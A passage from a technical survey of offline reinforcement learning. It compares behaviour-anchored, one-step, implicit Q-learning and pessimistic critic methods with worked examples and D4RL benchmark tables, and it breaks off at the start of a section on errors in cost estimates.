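Suppose in some state the behaviour policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and their true values are 1 and 2. The behaviour policy's average value is then 1.1. A support constraint that allows any action the behaviour policy takes at least 5% of the time lets the learned policy always take B, which raises the average to 2.

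A distribution constraint limits the change in the probabilities themselves. One common form subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \frac1h\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a\mid s) \propto \beta(a\mid s)\,e^{hQ(s,a)}$$

A small $h$ anchors the policy strongly to the data. In the example, the policy takes B 23% of the time at $h=1$, 69% at $h=3$ and 94% at $h=5$. Under either constraint, the policy gives zero probability to a third action that the behaviour policy never takes, however high the critic's estimate for that action.

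Sampling candidates, as BCQ does, lies in between. The chance that at least one of $n$ samples is B is $1-0.9^n$, which is 41% for five samples and 97% for 32. The number of samples therefore determines how strongly the method keeps the policy near the data.

Letting the policy always take B is risky when B's value is estimated from little data. Suppose the dataset has 45 outcomes for A and 5 for B, each with variance 1, and B's true mean is 0.5 lower than A's. B's sample mean will still be higher about one time in seven, and the support-constrained policy will then always take B. With the KL penalty at $h=1$, the policy would still mostly take A unless B's sample mean were higher by more than 2.2.

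Kumar and colleagues built BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) to approximate a support constraint, following their bound on restricted backups. The actor maximises the lowest value from several critics, subject to a limit on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its actions $x$ and the behaviour policy's actions $y$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)} + \overline{k(y,y')}$$

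The kernel $k$ is a similarity score that falls with distance, and the bars denote averages over pairs of samples. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the MMD, averaged over states, below 0.05. To compute a target, BEAR samples several actions from the actor and uses the one with the highest value.

Exact MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it isn't a support measure. Kumar and colleagues rely on estimates from small samples. In their simulations with bell-shaped distributions, such an estimate was about as low for a uniform distribution over the same range as for the original distribution. This tolerance for a flatter policy doesn't necessarily extend to one that concentrates on a rare action. If A and B are one unit apart and the kernel is $e^{-\text{distance}/10}$, one of BEAR's settings, a policy that always takes B has an average MMD of 0.39 for any number of samples.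 An exact limit of 0.05 in that state would allow B only 21% of the time. BEAR applies its limit to the average across states, so the policy can exceed it in some of them, but this is still not a true support constraint.

The experiments still favour it over BCQ. Kumar and colleagues collected a million transitions each from a random, a partly trained ("medium") and a near-optimal policy for several simulated robots:

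| Data | BEAR | BCQ | TD3 without an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Better than the data | Poor | Often good |
| Medium | Far ahead of both others | Often close to cloning | Far behind BEAR |
| Near-optimal | Matches the data | Good, close to cloning | Fails |

BEAR and BCQ differ in more than how they keep the policy near the data, so a test within BEAR is more informative. Kumar and colleagues replaced its MMD constraint with a KL constraint. On medium-quality data, the KL version did worse than the MMD version on Hopper and Walker2d, even after extensive tuning, but worked well on HalfCheetah. BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

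### Adding a cloning loss

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, needs neither a generative model nor a constraint solver. It adds the squared error of behaviour cloning to TD3's actor objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,w\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\,\right], \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{\frac1N\sum_i |Q(s_i,a_i)|}$$

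Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of $N$ transitions. Dividing by the average magnitude of the critic's values keeps the balance between the two terms the same when all rewards are multiplied by a positive constant. Fujimoto and Gu use $\alpha = 2.5$ throughout and normalise each state variable to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The critic is unchanged. Its loss, as given in *SelfBC* (2024), still uses the policy's own next action, with a little noise added, and the lower of two critics' values. The anchor therefore protects the targets only by keeping the policy near the data.

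The squared-error anchor pulls the policy towards the average recorded action rather than any particular one. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* shows that the squared error equals the squared distance from that average plus a constant. If half the recorded drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the anchor pulls the policy towards driving straight at it. No recorded driver did this, so the critic has no data on its cost.

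TD3+BC scored a total of 979 on 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 595 for cloning and 1,500 for an expert. Its largest gain over cloning was for Walker2d on a mix of medium and expert data, where the score rose from 12 to 101. On medium data alone, the score rose from 30 to 99.5 for Hopper and from 11 to 80 for Walker2d. These figures depend on the version of the benchmark. With newer medium data for Hopper, TD3+BC scored 59 instead of 99.5. TD3+BC did badly on long tasks. In D4RL's AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal, it averaged more than 70 in the small maze, 3 and 11 on the two medium datasets, and almost nothing in the large maze.

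Fujimoto and Gu also looked at the worst of ten test episodes. For every offline method they tested, including their own, the worst episode often scored far below the average, while policies trained online varied little between episodes. A policy with an acceptable average cost could therefore still have some episodes with very high cost.

### Evaluating only the behaviour policy

One-step methods remove the learned policy from the critic's targets altogether. They train the critic on

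$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the next action in the recording. This estimates $Q^\beta$, the value of taking an action and then following the behaviour policy. Only after the critic has finished training does the method improve the policy, once, with an anchor. Behaviour value estimation on Atari used similar targets, but without an anchor on the final policy, and the forked tandem agents collapsed in that situation.

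Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared one-step learning with two alternatives that re-evaluate each improved policy. The multi-step version trains critic and policy to convergence in each of several rounds, and the iterative version alternates single updates, like an ordinary actor-critic method. All three used the same KL penalty. The table averages their scores over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper:

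| Data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 75 | 57 | 59 |
| Medium and expert | 102 | 90 | 95 |
| Random | 7 | 11 | 10 |

Repeated improvement helped only on random data, mainly for HalfCheetah. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium data for this robot, a small share of medium data was enough for the one-step method to perform better. They chose each method's anchor strength from six values by testing in the environment, which a purely offline user can't do.

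They suggest two reasons why iteration does worse. As a policy moves away from the behaviour policy, less of the data is relevant to it, so its value estimates become noisier. The iterative method also evaluates every new policy with the same data, so it repeatedly selects actions favoured by the same errors. To separate these effects, they saved policies from iterative runs on HalfCheetah and trained fresh critics for them on held-out data. The fresh critics' squared errors grew as the policies moved away, but these critics did not show the original critic's overestimation. Reusing the data therefore caused the bias, while distance from the data increased the overall error.

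### Implicit Q-learning

A one-step critic assumes that the agent goes back to the behaviour policy after one action, so it undervalues actions that pay off only if the agent also acts better later. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of continuing with good recorded actions. It trains two networks:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right| u^2\,\right], \quad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

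$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The first loss is expectile regression. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $V$ is above the action's value and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.9$, the loss weights an error nine times as heavily when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, so $V$ settles near the values of the better recorded actions. In the two-action example, $V$ is 1.10 at $\tau=0.5$, which is the behaviour policy's average, 1.50 at $\tau=0.9$ and 1.92 at $\tau=0.99$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 2, the value of the best recorded action.

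Both losses use only recorded actions, so the critic never has to extrapolate to an unseen one. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies the optimality-based target as the main difference from earlier one-step methods. Selection error remains, because if B's estimate is too high by chance, a large $\tau$ moves $V$ towards it. For a cost, $\tau$ would be below 0.5, and $V$ would move towards the underestimated costs of recorded actions.

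IQL then extracts a policy with advantage-weighted cloning:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[e^{h(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

This is behaviour cloning that gives better actions more weight, and it approximates the solution of the KL-penalised problem above. The critic doesn't depend on the policy, so researchers can compare ways of extracting a policy from one fixed critic.

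### How tight the anchor should be

In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests on medium HalfCheetah data, the iterative method often improved at first and then got much worse unless a strong constraint kept the policy near the data. With a strong constraint, all three methods performed about equally well. The one-step method was less sensitive to the constraint's strength, and usually did best with a weaker one.

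*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* varies TD3+BC's $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 80 on nine D4RL datasets, with medium, expert and replay data (the experience an agent stored while it was learning). A larger $\alpha$ gives the critic more influence and so weakens the anchor to the data. The paper also tests a chain of four actors. Only the first is anchored to the data, with a quarter of the nominal $\alpha$, and each later actor is anchored to the one before it. The first actor supplies the next actions for the critic's targets, and the last one chooses the agent's actions.

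| $\alpha$ | TD3+BC, average score | TD3+BC, results below 20 | Four actors, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–3 | 66.6 | 0% | 69.1 |
| 5–20 | 41.9 | 28% | 79.9 |
| 24–80 | 19.3 | 67% | 41.4 |

Constraining the policy too weakly lowered TD3+BC's scores far more than constraining it too strongly. At $\alpha=0.2$, where the policy nearly copies the data, the average score was still 62.6, because none of these datasets came from a random policy and copying them worked reasonably well. The best single value of $\alpha$ tested was 3, close to Fujimoto and Gu's default.

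Most of the four actors' 38-point advantage comes from the tighter anchor on the first actor. In the middle row, the last actor scored 9 points more than the first, so the first scored about 71. The first actor trains exactly like TD3+BC with a quarter of the $\alpha$, so about 29 of the 38 points come from that change. The remaining 9 come from the later actors, which move further from the data without affecting the critic's targets. With a weaker anchor ($\alpha$ from 24 to 40), the later actors added nothing.

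Moving the anchor from actor to actor doesn't seem to matter much. In a control experiment that kept the first actor as the anchor for all later actors, the average score differed by less than a point. Together with the one-step results, this suggests that the critic's targets need a tight anchor and that the final policy can sometimes use a looser one. However, the high-scoring range was known only after testing, and choosing a setting on two robots and applying it to the third gave mixed results.

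### Does an anchored policy only copy the data?

A common objection to keeping the policy near the data is that a constraint tight enough to be safe leaves no room for improvement. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this problem in a one-step task. The value of a two-dimensional action is $-\|a\|^2$, so the best action is $(0,0)$, but the recorded actions scatter around $(2,2)$ with variance 1 in each direction. TD3+BC stopped short of the best action with three different forms of the behavior-cloning term.

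The TD3+BC objective makes the size of the effect clear. With a perfect critic the average recorded value has size 10, so $w = 2.5/10 = 0.25$, and the objective is largest at

$$a = \frac{1}{1+0.25}\,(2,2) = (1.6,\,1.6)$$

The policy moves only a fifth of the way to the best action, although the critic is right everywhere. More data wouldn't help.

BCQ tends to score about the same as behaviour cloning on medium-quality data, which fits the objection. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* also fits it, since it reports that even methods designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform a single behaviour policy on Atari.

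But other results show improvement over cloning. On Hopper's replay data, cloning scored 21 in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests, while a one-step method with advantage-weighted cloning scored 94. On Walker2d's replay data, cloning scored 24 and the KL version of the one-step method scored 72. Replay data come from many versions of a policy, so a method can use a critic to favour the better actions while staying close to the data. On random data, no one-step method scored above 8.

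The dataset also limits how far an anchored policy can reduce cost. If the behaviour policy's average cost is 12 and the budget is 10, a policy that stays too close to it can't meet the budget. A looser anchor may help, but the predicted reduction in cost is real only if the cost critic is accurate for the actions the looser anchor newly allows.

### When the critic is not the main limit

Two anchored methods can get very different results from the same critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this in 7,744 training runs across eight environments. They varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately, and combined several critics, including one-step and IQL critics, with three ways of extracting a policy:

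- Advantage-weighted cloning.
- DDPG+BC, which directly maximises the critic's value plus a cloning term, as TD3+BC does.
- Choosing the highest-valued of several actions sampled from a cloned policy.

The extraction method often affected performance more than the choice of critic did. DDPG+BC was almost always best, and advantage-weighted cloning was often far behind. On two datasets collected by exploratory policies, advantage-weighted cloning did very badly with either critic.

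Park and colleagues give several reasons. Advantage-weighted cloning can only average recorded actions, while DDPG+BC can move somewhat beyond them if the critic's values keep rising. Exponential weights can also let a few examples dominate training, since a transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$. And because every weight is positive, a flexible network can raise the probability of every recorded action, good or bad, and end up simply copying the data.

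The recommendation to always use DDPG+BC may be too strong. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, a policy that maximised an IQL critic's value plus a cloning term collapsed on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, while advantage-weighted cloning kept its high scores. This shows that a policy can fail even when no unseen action enters the critic's targets. It doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned, because the settings that keep each policy near the data aren't on the same scale.

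Park and colleagues then examined how well policies handle unfamiliar states. They continued training IQL agents online in six D4RL tasks and measured the error between the agents' actions and an expert's. In many tasks, this error fell in the states the agents visited but hardly changed in states from the dataset, including held-out ones. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Keeping a policy's actions close to those in the dataset doesn't address errors in unfamiliar states, because the dataset has no actions recorded for those states.

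One remedy was broader data. Datasets from experts with more noise in their actions generally gave better policies, although the recorded actions were worse. Another was to adjust each action while the agent runs, using the critic's gradient:

$$a \leftarrow a + \epsilon\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. This improved results in many tasks. For a cost critic the step would go in the opposite direction, towards lower estimated cost, in the very states where the critic has the least data.

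Critic error may still matter, because all the critics in the study learned without using the policy's own actions in their targets and so already avoided the worst form of bootstrapping error. The choice of critic mattered more in the large AntMaze, where rewards are rare and trajectories long, which agrees with the evidence on long horizons.

### Flow and diffusion policies

Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action through a series of small changes. They can represent several separate groups of actions, such as steering left and steering right, without averaging them. But the probability of a given action is hard to compute, which makes it harder to apply a KL penalty or the usual corrections for multi-step targets.

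*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (HQL) lists several ways to improve such policies, including training them with the critic's values and choosing the best of several samples. The paper's gate also doesn't require probabilities. If the target policy is the behaviour policy reweighted by $e^{hQ}$, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the critic's values and a normalising average that can be estimated from samples. As $h$ grows, the correction becomes HQL's comparison with the best of $N$ samples.

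SHARSA and MAC, from the previous section, also choose among samples from flow policies, much as BCQ did with an older kind of generative model. In the purely offline tests, both beat $n$-step SAC, which used a simpler policy and a cloning term, on the eight-cube task but did worse in the giant humanoid maze. The methods also differ in backup length and in whether they use a learned model of the environment, so the scores don't isolate the flow policy's contribution. Still, the mixed results show that using a more expressive policy to stay near the data doesn't make offline learning reliable on long tasks.

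Sampling more actions isn't always safer, because it gives the policy more safe actions to choose from but also more chances to find an error in the cost critic. If 1% of a generative model's samples are unlike anything in the data, a set of 10 contains at least one of them about 10% of the time, and a set of 100 about 63% of the time. If the critic greatly underestimates the cost of such an action, the policy will select it.

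## Benchmark evidence on pessimistic value estimates

A behaviour anchor limits how far the policy can exploit the critic's errors but doesn't correct them. Pessimistic methods change the critic, lowering its estimates for poorly supported actions so that the policy is less likely to choose them. Nobody can calculate the penalty that the theory requires for a deep network, so practical methods use a measurable substitute, such as how rare an action is in the data or how much several critics' estimates of its value differ.

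### Conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced the best-known method of this kind, CQL, in 2020. It adds one term to the critic's usual loss:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the ordinary target. The term in round brackets lowers the values of actions that the policy would take and raises the values of recorded actions, and $\alpha \ge 0$ sets its strength.

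If the critic is a table, setting the derivative for one entry to zero gives

$$\alpha\left(\pi(a\mid s)-\beta(a\mid s)\right) + \beta(a\mid s)\left(Q(s,a)-\bar y\right) = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; Q(s,a) = \bar y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target for that action. An action that the policy takes exactly as often as the data do keeps its value. If the policy always takes an action that makes up 5% of the data, that action loses $19\alpha$, while every action the policy has abandoned gains $\alpha$.

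Averaged over the policy's own actions, the change in each round is

$$-\alpha\sum_a \frac{\left(\pi(a\mid s)-\beta(a\mid s)\right)^2}{\beta(a\mid s)}$$

which is never positive. The lower-bound theorem follows from this. For a fixed policy, the estimated value of each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, as long as $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error.

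The theorem bounds the policy's average value in a state, not the value of each action, and the estimates for recorded actions can be too high. A variant that only lowers values bounds the value of every action, but its estimates are much lower. The proof assumes that values are stored in a table and that the data contain every action in every recorded state. The paper extends the result to linear critics and some neural networks, but not to deep networks in general.

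### One recorded and one unrecorded action

Suppose that in some state the data contain only action A, whose target is 10. An ordinary critic extrapolates a value of 12 for the unrecorded action B, so the policy chooses B. In a table, the CQL penalty would lower B without limit, because B has no squared error to hold it in place. In a network, B shares weights with other inputs and is harder to move. A crude way to represent this resistance is an extra term that ties B loosely to its extrapolated value:

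$$\alpha\left(Q(B)-Q(A)\right) + \tfrac12\left(Q(A)-10\right)^2 + 0.05\left(Q(B)-12\right)^2$$

The minimum is at $Q(A) = 10+\alpha$ and $Q(B) = 12-10\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Higher-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | B |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 11 | B |
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 10 | A |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | A |

The ranking changes at $\alpha \approx 0.18$. This corrects a mistake if B's true value is 4, but loses 2 in value if it is 12. The loss is the same in both cases because the data contain no outcome of B.

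A correct ranking also takes a smaller penalty than a valid bound. If B is really worth 4, $\alpha = 0.2$ is enough to make the policy choose A, but the estimate for B is then still 10 and doesn't fall to 4 until $\alpha = 0.8$. A user who needs the estimate itself, for instance to check a budget, needs the larger penalty.

These figures apply while the policy chooses B. Once it switches to A, it matches the data and the penalty disappears. The main version of CQL avoids this abrupt change by replacing the policy's average Q-value with $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Minimising this term mostly lowers the values of whichever actions the critic currently rates highest.

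### Estimated and true values

The CQL paper compares the values that several methods predicted for their policies with the discounted returns those policies earned. The table shows the predicted value minus the true return on three Hopper datasets. The methods in the two middle columns use the lowest estimate from several critics, without the CQL penalty.

| Data | CQL | 2 critics | 20 critics | BEAR |
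|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |
| Replay | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |

A Hopper expert earns a reward of about 3 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a discounted return is at most about 300. CQL's underestimates are modest on this scale. The variant that only lowers values underestimated returns by 157, 23 and 151.

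These are averages over states, so the paper also checked how the critics ranked actions by comparing the recorded action's value with the highest value among several uniformly random actions. BEAR's critic generally rated the best random action higher, while CQL's generally rated the recorded action higher. On expert data, BEAR's gap kept growing and its policy eventually got worse. An anchor can therefore keep the predicted value of the policy fairly accurate while the critic still gives higher values to actions missing from its data.

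### Benchmark results for CQL

In the 2020 tests, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on data from a single policy and did much better on mixtures. With Hopper data from a random policy and an expert, it scored 110.5, while the next best method scored 11.1. It scored about 15 on both large AntMaze datasets, where every other method scored zero. With 1% of the Atari data, it earned 14,012 points in *Q\*bert*, compared with 384 for the best alternative. But with 10%, another method did better in two of the five games.

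Simpler anchored methods soon matched CQL on the movement tasks. In *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) compared methods on newer versions of 15 movement datasets. CQL averaged 67.3, TD3+BC 67.6 and IQL 68.9. CQL's results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 28.5 across four runs on medium Hopper data. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) could not reproduce CQL's AntMaze scores despite extensive tuning.

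### Penalising disagreement between critics

CQL penalises an action according to how often it appears in the data, but a critic may predict some unrecorded actions well, such as one that differs only slightly from a recorded action. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, penalise disagreement between critics instead. Their method, SAC-N, trains $N$ critics from different starting weights and uses the lowest estimate, both in the targets and when training the actor.

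If the critics' estimates for an action follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest estimate is on average $0.56\sigma$ below the mean with two critics, $1.54\sigma$ with ten and $3.04\sigma$ with 500. Choosing the action with the highest estimate from ten equally good actions overestimates its value by the same $1.54\sigma$ on average.

On medium HalfCheetah data, the value estimates of ten critics varied much more for random actions than for recorded ones, so the method penalised random actions more heavily, as An and colleagues intended. With enough critics, SAC-N scored clearly higher than CQL on medium data for HalfCheetah and Hopper. But it needed as many as 500 critics on Hopper, which is consistent with the huge overestimates that 20 critics produced in the CQL paper.

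An ensemble needs so many critics because networks trained on the same data tend to extrapolate in the same way. Suppose ten critics agree that a recorded action is worth 5, and that in one direction they predict an average rise of about 3 per unit, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across critics. Two units away, their estimates average 11 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the lowest is about 10.7. This agreement makes the estimate look reliable, but if the true value there is 2, using the lowest estimate instead of the average only reduces the error from 9 to about 8.7.

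An and colleagues found that SAC-N performed worse when its critics' slopes were more alike. Their second method, EDAC, adds a loss term that pushes the slopes apart, and it needs as few as a tenth as many critics. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes better uncertainty estimates to this diversity. But pushing the slopes apart doesn't guarantee that the critics' estimates will differ most where their errors are largest.

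### Shared targets can cancel the penalty

All the critics in SAC-N train on the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this common design can make estimates too high. In their analysis of very wide networks, each later backup multiplies the uncertainty by weights that describe how the network generalises, and some of these weights can be negative. For example, if two actions have uncertainties of 1 and 2 and the weights are 1 and −0.8, the total penalty is

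$$1 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 2 = -0.6$$

Subtracting the negative penalty raises the estimate by 0.6. If each critic learns from its own targets, the method computes the disagreement only at the end, as a standard deviation, which can't be negative. In 221 of 1,000 small simulated problems with linear critics, shared targets turned the penalty into a bonus for at least one action.

MSG trains its critics independently and subtracts four or eight standard deviations from their mean when it trains the policy. With 64 critics, it scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two large AntMaze datasets, where IQL's reported scores were 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets failed completely on the harder AntMaze tasks. On the movement tasks, MSG did no better with 64 critics than with four.

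However, independent critics can't make up for information missing from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG can need an additional CQL-style penalty when the data come only from an expert. Such data contain no bad actions, so none of the critics is trained on bad outcomes. The extra penalty also helped with Hopper and Walker2d, where small deviations can have large consequences.

Training 64 critics was about a ninth as fast as training one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights use less compute, and they did reasonably well on movement tasks but failed in AntMaze under most settings.

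### When pessimism goes too far

Penalties accumulate through repeated backups just as errors do. According to *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), penalising the estimate repeatedly makes the final bound far too low. The penalties can change which action the policy chooses in a state because they aren't equal across actions. They are larger for actions that are rare in the data, including good ones.

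Lyu and colleagues argue that strong penalties also create a cliff at the edge of the data, which interferes with generalisation. Their method MCQ gives the policy's actions a target of their own. It draws ten actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and uses the highest of their values as the target $y'$. The critic's loss is

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[(Q(s,a)-y')^2\right]$$

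In the example with A and B, this pulls the estimated value of B towards 10, the value of A. The policy then gains nothing by choosing B over A, but the critic doesn't have to give B a very low value.

MCQ averaged 79.2 on the 15 movement datasets, 12 points more than CQL. The gains were largest on random and medium data, and the two methods scored similarly on expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. MCQ's performance depends heavily on the weight $w$. Setting $w = 1$ gives ordinary SAC, and values from 0.7 to just below 1 generally worked. At 0.5 or 0.3, the critic's estimates collapsed because the invented targets outweighed the recorded rewards.

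Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's penalty but change the targets. Their method, CPQL, works backwards along recorded segments of up to five steps:

$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,Y_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $V(s_{t+1})$ is the critic's value for the learned policy's action, and $\lambda$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the weight on cost. With exact updates, the critic converges to the value of a policy that follows the recorded behaviour with probability $\lambda$ at each step and the learned policy otherwise. An error in the value of the learned policy's action therefore has less influence, so a smaller $\alpha$ is enough. With $\lambda = 0.7$, for example, an overestimate of 8 raises the preceding target by 2.4, ignoring discounting.

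CPQL averaged 83.5 on the same 15 movement datasets. On Walker2d, its score depended much less on $\alpha$ than CQL's did, which matters to a user who can't run the policy to tune the penalty. In AntMaze, CPQL averaged 66, compared with 51 for CQL and 46 for MCQ, so MCQ's advantage over CQL didn't hold on these longer tasks.

However, the targets include poor recorded actions, which Kim and Oh acknowledge can hurt performance on low-quality data. Setting $\lambda = 0$ for such data restores one-step targets. They also prove that, with a suitable penalty, the mixture of recorded and learned behaviour does at least as well as the behaviour policy, but this guarantee doesn't cover the learned actor on its own.

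### Learning without a penalty

A pessimistic agent plans for outcomes near the worst that the data allow. A Bayesian agent instead plans for the average over all the environments that might have produced the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) takes the Bayesian approach with a method called NEUBAY, first released in December 2025.

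They illustrate this with a two-armed bandit. The data contain only arm 0, which pays a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, and the agent will make 100 choices. With a strong enough penalty, the agent always chooses arm 0. A Bayesian agent tries the unknown arm for a while and then settles on the better one. If it tries the unknown arm ten times and that arm pays 20% of the time, it loses three rewards on average compared with always choosing arm 0. If the unknown arm pays 80% of the time and the agent stays with it, it gains 30 on average.

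NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment on the data and treats them as a sample of the possible environments. Its policy has a memory, so it can adapt to what happens during an episode. Training works as follows:

1. Pick one model and a starting point from a recorded trajectory.
2. Let the policy act in that model, without any penalty for unfamiliar actions.
3. Stop when the models disagree more about the next step than they do about any recorded step.
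4. Train the actor and critic on a mixture of imagined and recorded data.

NEUBAY replaces the penalty with long imagined trajectories. After $H$ steps, the critic's estimate enters the target with weight $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight is 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 250, so most of the target then consists of predicted rewards. This reduces bootstrapping error but relies on the models staying accurate for hundreds of steps. The stopping rule and layer normalisation inside the models limit their errors. NEUBAY still uses disagreement, but to decide how far to trust the models rather than to lower values.

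Ni and colleagues tested this by stopping earlier, with the threshold lowered to a level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded steps exceed. The average score on 12 D4RL movement datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critic severely overestimated values.

At its normal setting, NEUBAY's 80.1 compares with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, 76.0 for EDAC and 61.6 for CQL. Across all 33 datasets in the study, its success depended on the data:

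| Data | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 datasets |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 datasets |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 datasets |

The method Ni and colleagues tested set new records on Walker2d with random data (34.1, up from 27.9) and on a task where a robot hand turns a pen (91.3, up from 74.1). On medium Hopper data it scored only 54.2, about half the best result. In AntMaze it averaged 28.8, while the best model-based competitor averaged 64.9. Ni and colleagues attribute the weaker results to narrow data, contacts that are hard to predict and rare rewards.

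Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects. Small penalties left the average on the D4RL movement tasks almost unchanged, and the largest lowered it to 57.4. But a suitable penalty raised the score on medium Hopper data from 54.2 to 105.8. In AntMaze, every penalty tested made the results much worse, so a penalty won't necessarily help just because the data are narrow.

### Which data favour pessimism

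*A Tutorial* (2025) states the usual rule that an agent often needs pessimism when the data cover only some of the states and actions. The benchmark scores support a more specific rule. The table averages the results for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d from the studies by Lyu, Kim, Ni and their colleagues.

| Data | Cloning | SAC, no penalty | CQL | MCQ | CPQL | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
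| Random | 2 | 14 | 10 | 26 | 31 | 32 |
| Medium | 56 | 19 | 58 | 78 | 85 | 80 |
| Replay | 25 | 3 | 72 | 83 | 87 | 94 |
| Medium and expert | 63 | 10 | 96 | 104 | 107 | 115 |
| Expert | 102 | 0 | 100 | 105 | 108 | – |

The case for pessimism is strongest when the data mix good and bad behaviour. On replay data, CQL scored almost three times as high as behaviour cloning, while SAC without a penalty failed. A pessimistic critic can compare recorded actions without favouring unrecorded ones. NEUBAY scored even higher on the replay data, so a penalty isn't the only way to use such data.

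SAC scored zero on expert data, so a method that learns values from such data needs some protection against bootstrapping error. But behaviour cloning did as well as CQL, and pessimism adds little when the recorded actions are already good.

On medium data from a single policy, CQL barely improved on behavior cloning, while MCQ and CPQL improved on it by more than 20 points. Learning from these data still requires some pessimism, but CQL's penalty was too strong or applied in the wrong places.

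Pessimism helps least on random data, where CQL scored slightly less than SAC, though nearly three-quarters of SAC's total comes from HalfCheetah. The recorded actions are poor, so penalising departures from them has little benefit. But a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on random Hopper data, from 24.5 to 48.2.

Most of these methods had settings that researchers tuned separately for each dataset, often by running the policy in the real environment. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't find the right amount of pessimism that way, so the choice depends as much on the consequences of a bad action as on the data. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for tasks where the agent can adapt by trial and error, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

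## Measuring the error of cost estimates

A cost critic can rank actions correctly and still be too inaccurate to check whether a policy stays within its budget. In a constrained learner, that check also sets the multiplier $\lambda$, so a wrong estimate changes how much weight the policy gives to cost. Several groups have compared cost estimates with the costs that policies incurred, mostly for agents that still collect data, and often found the estimates too low.

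### How a low estimate changes the price of cost

Suppose the limit is 10, the policy's true long-term cost is 15 and the critic estimates 8. With a step size of 0.1, each multiplier update based on the estimate changes $\lambda$ by $0.1 \times (8-10) = -0.2$, whereas the true cost would change it by $+0.5$. While the policy stays the same, the two versions of $\lambda$ move apart:

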